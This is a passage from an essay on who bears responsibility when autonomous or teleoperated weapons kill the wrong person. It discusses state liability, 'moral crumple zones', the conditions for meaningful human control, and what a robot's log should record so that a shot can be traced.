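Some lawyers and governments think the responsibility gap Sparrow described in 2007 is exaggerated. They argue that weapons have always malfunctioned, and the law has dealt with this without holding the weapon responsible. Commanders must choose suitable weapons, states answer for their armed forces, and a court can convict a pilot who fires recklessly. If everyone took reasonable care and the shopkeeper still died, that may be an accident for which nobody deserves punishment. The experts' text is consistent with this view because it states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

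The reply is convincing about real accidents. It is less so when several people each make a small mistake. Suppose an engineer, a tester, a trainer, a commander and a pilot each add a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong person, and the chances are independent. Together they produce

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent

or about one wrongful hit in 20 shots. A court might find that each person's mistake was too small to count as criminal, although together they made the robot too dangerous to use near civilians. State responsibility can cover all the mistakes at once, which makes it the best legal answer to this kind of harm. But the family would have to depend on the state that killed their relative to investigate itself and pay.

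In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons as a "war tort", a civil wrong that, unlike a war crime, would not require intent. The idea would also suit a machine that copies its pilot's movements, when software has spoiled the pilot's aim. Compensation would not depend on finding the pilot guilty, and having to pay for the harm would give armies a reason to reduce software errors. States could adopt such a scheme without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous, although few seem eager to pay.

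### The person nearest the accident

When responsibility is divided, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

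One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the systems that made those mistakes likely.

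The law can follow the same pattern, as a road accident shows. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and did not charge the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

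Vasquez was at fault, and the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't excuse an operator who wasn't watching. The idea is useful because it draws attention to the people who gave her a job that humans do badly. Hawley defended the Patriot officer on similar grounds.

The pilot of a mirrored machine is unusually exposed to this kind of blame. An investigator could play film of the pilot's arm rising beside film of the robot's arm rising and the shopkeeper falling. The two movements would look like one act, and a one-centimetre difference at the muzzle would be invisible. Carro and Lagnado's participants tended to blame the human more than the AI, and here the human would appear to have made every movement.

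The pilot's risk of being blamed is greatest under shared control, because the ability to override the machine makes it look as though the pilot accepted every correction. Full control reduces this risk only if the software doesn't adjust the pilot's aim. The risk is lower when the machine finishes the attack itself, at least if everyone knows that the link had failed. A machine that can refuse commands may add to the blame if the pilot dismissed a warning, even if hundreds of other warnings had turned out to be false.

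### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats used it for years without agreeing on what it meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

One condition, called tracking, requires the whole system, including its people and machines, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the pilot's reason for firing is that a man has a rifle, the shot should depend on whether he has one. If he drops it and raises his hands, the system should not fire.

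The other condition, tracing, requires that the result can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Naming someone on a form does not meet this condition if that person did not know the software could move the muzzle.

In the shopkeeper's case, the system failed the tracking condition under all four arrangements, since the pilot had a reason to shoot the fighter and none to shoot anyone else. Tracing gives different answers. Under shared control, it might lead to an engineer who knew how the software averaged the aim, or to a commander who had read the test reports. Perhaps nobody meets the condition if the engineer didn't know how the army would use the software and the commander knew the battlefield but not the mathematics. An army could address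 this by making one person learn both the mathematics and its use on the battlefield before the robot carries live ammunition.

Neither condition requires the pilot to control the machine directly. A drone that broke off whenever a civilian appeared might track its pilot's reasons better than one the pilot steered with a half-second delay. This is a serious argument against treating full control as the only meaningful kind. But tracking is very hard for software working alone, which would have to recognise surrender and other facts that present systems handle badly.

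The tracking test also requires deciding whose reasons the machine should respond to. A pilot, a commander and an engineer may want different things, and the army may be committing crimes. The drones in Kherson responded closely to pilots who knew exactly what they were doing, so tracing responsibility to those pilots is easy. But the drones pass the tracking test only if a wish to terrorise civilians can count as a relevant moral reason, and it surely can't. An engineer who measured only how faithfully the machine obeyed would miss this failure.

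### What a log must record

Nobody can trace a shot to the right person without a record of who did what. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the chairman's draft at the Geneva talks no longer required a weapon's effects to be traceable and explainable to those responsible for it. The Red Cross paper shows that a similar requirement was in the draft report by July. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September text dropped it again, along with references to predictability and reliability. Even without an international requirement, states can require their own armies to keep logs.

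A log for a mirrored machine has to keep the pilot's commands separate from everything the software did to them.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The pilot's tracked pose and switch presses, before any processing | What the pilot did |
| The pose after retargeting | Whether the translation between bodies moved the aim |
| The software's own command, its share of control and any limit it applied | How the software changed the pilot's command |
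| Joint angles, the direction of the muzzle and the signal to the firing mechanism | What the robot did |
| The picture on the pilot's display, including labels, warnings and delay | What the pilot could have known |
| Each target mark and any later change to it | Whether the software switched targets |
| Attempts to override or stop the machine, and their results | Whether the pilot tried to prevent the shot |
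| The software version, the settings and who approved them | Which engineers and commanders made earlier choices |

For the fatal shot under shared control, an investigator could convert each stage into a point of aim at the shopkeeper's distance. Suppose the log gives these distances to the left of the fighter:

| Stage | Point of aim | Change at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own movement | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
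| After retargeting | 0.2 m | 0.1 m |
| After the software's correction | 1.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Muzzle when the rifle fired | 1.0 m | −0.1 m |

Nearly all of the error came from the software. If the log had kept only the final command, the shot would have looked like the pilot's bad aim. It would also be a mistake to assume that the robot obeyed the recorded command, the way the operators at Three Mile Island assumed that their valve had closed when commanded.

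Subtraction can mislead if the pilot was reacting to the software. A force might have pushed the pilot's hand left, or the pilot might have leaned left to compensate for an earlier correction to the right. The log therefore needs to include the forces on the pilot and several seconds of movement before the shot.

The clocks on the suit and the robot must also agree. If the muzzle is swinging at 30 degrees a second and the clocks differ by 20 milliseconds, the calculated aim is wrong by 0.6 degrees, or about half a metre at 50 metres. Keeping the error within five centimetres at that distance would require the clocks to agree to within about two milliseconds.

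Storage is hardly a problem. Recording 31 joint angles 400 times a second, with four bytes for each, takes about 180 megabytes an hour, far less than good video. Making sure the log survives is harder. An exploding drone destroys its own memory, and jamming can stop it from sending data in the last seconds, when the software is in charge. A robot with a rifle is more likely to come back with its log, but if the enemy captures it, the log could reveal how the robot chooses its movements. Encryption would reduce that risk.

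The army will usually hold the only copy of each log, and it may prefer an explanation that blames the pilot to one that would require grounding every robot of the same type. Each log could carry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone edits the file. If an independent body received the fingerprint soon after each mission, the army could keep the log secret during the war but could not alter it later without being found out.
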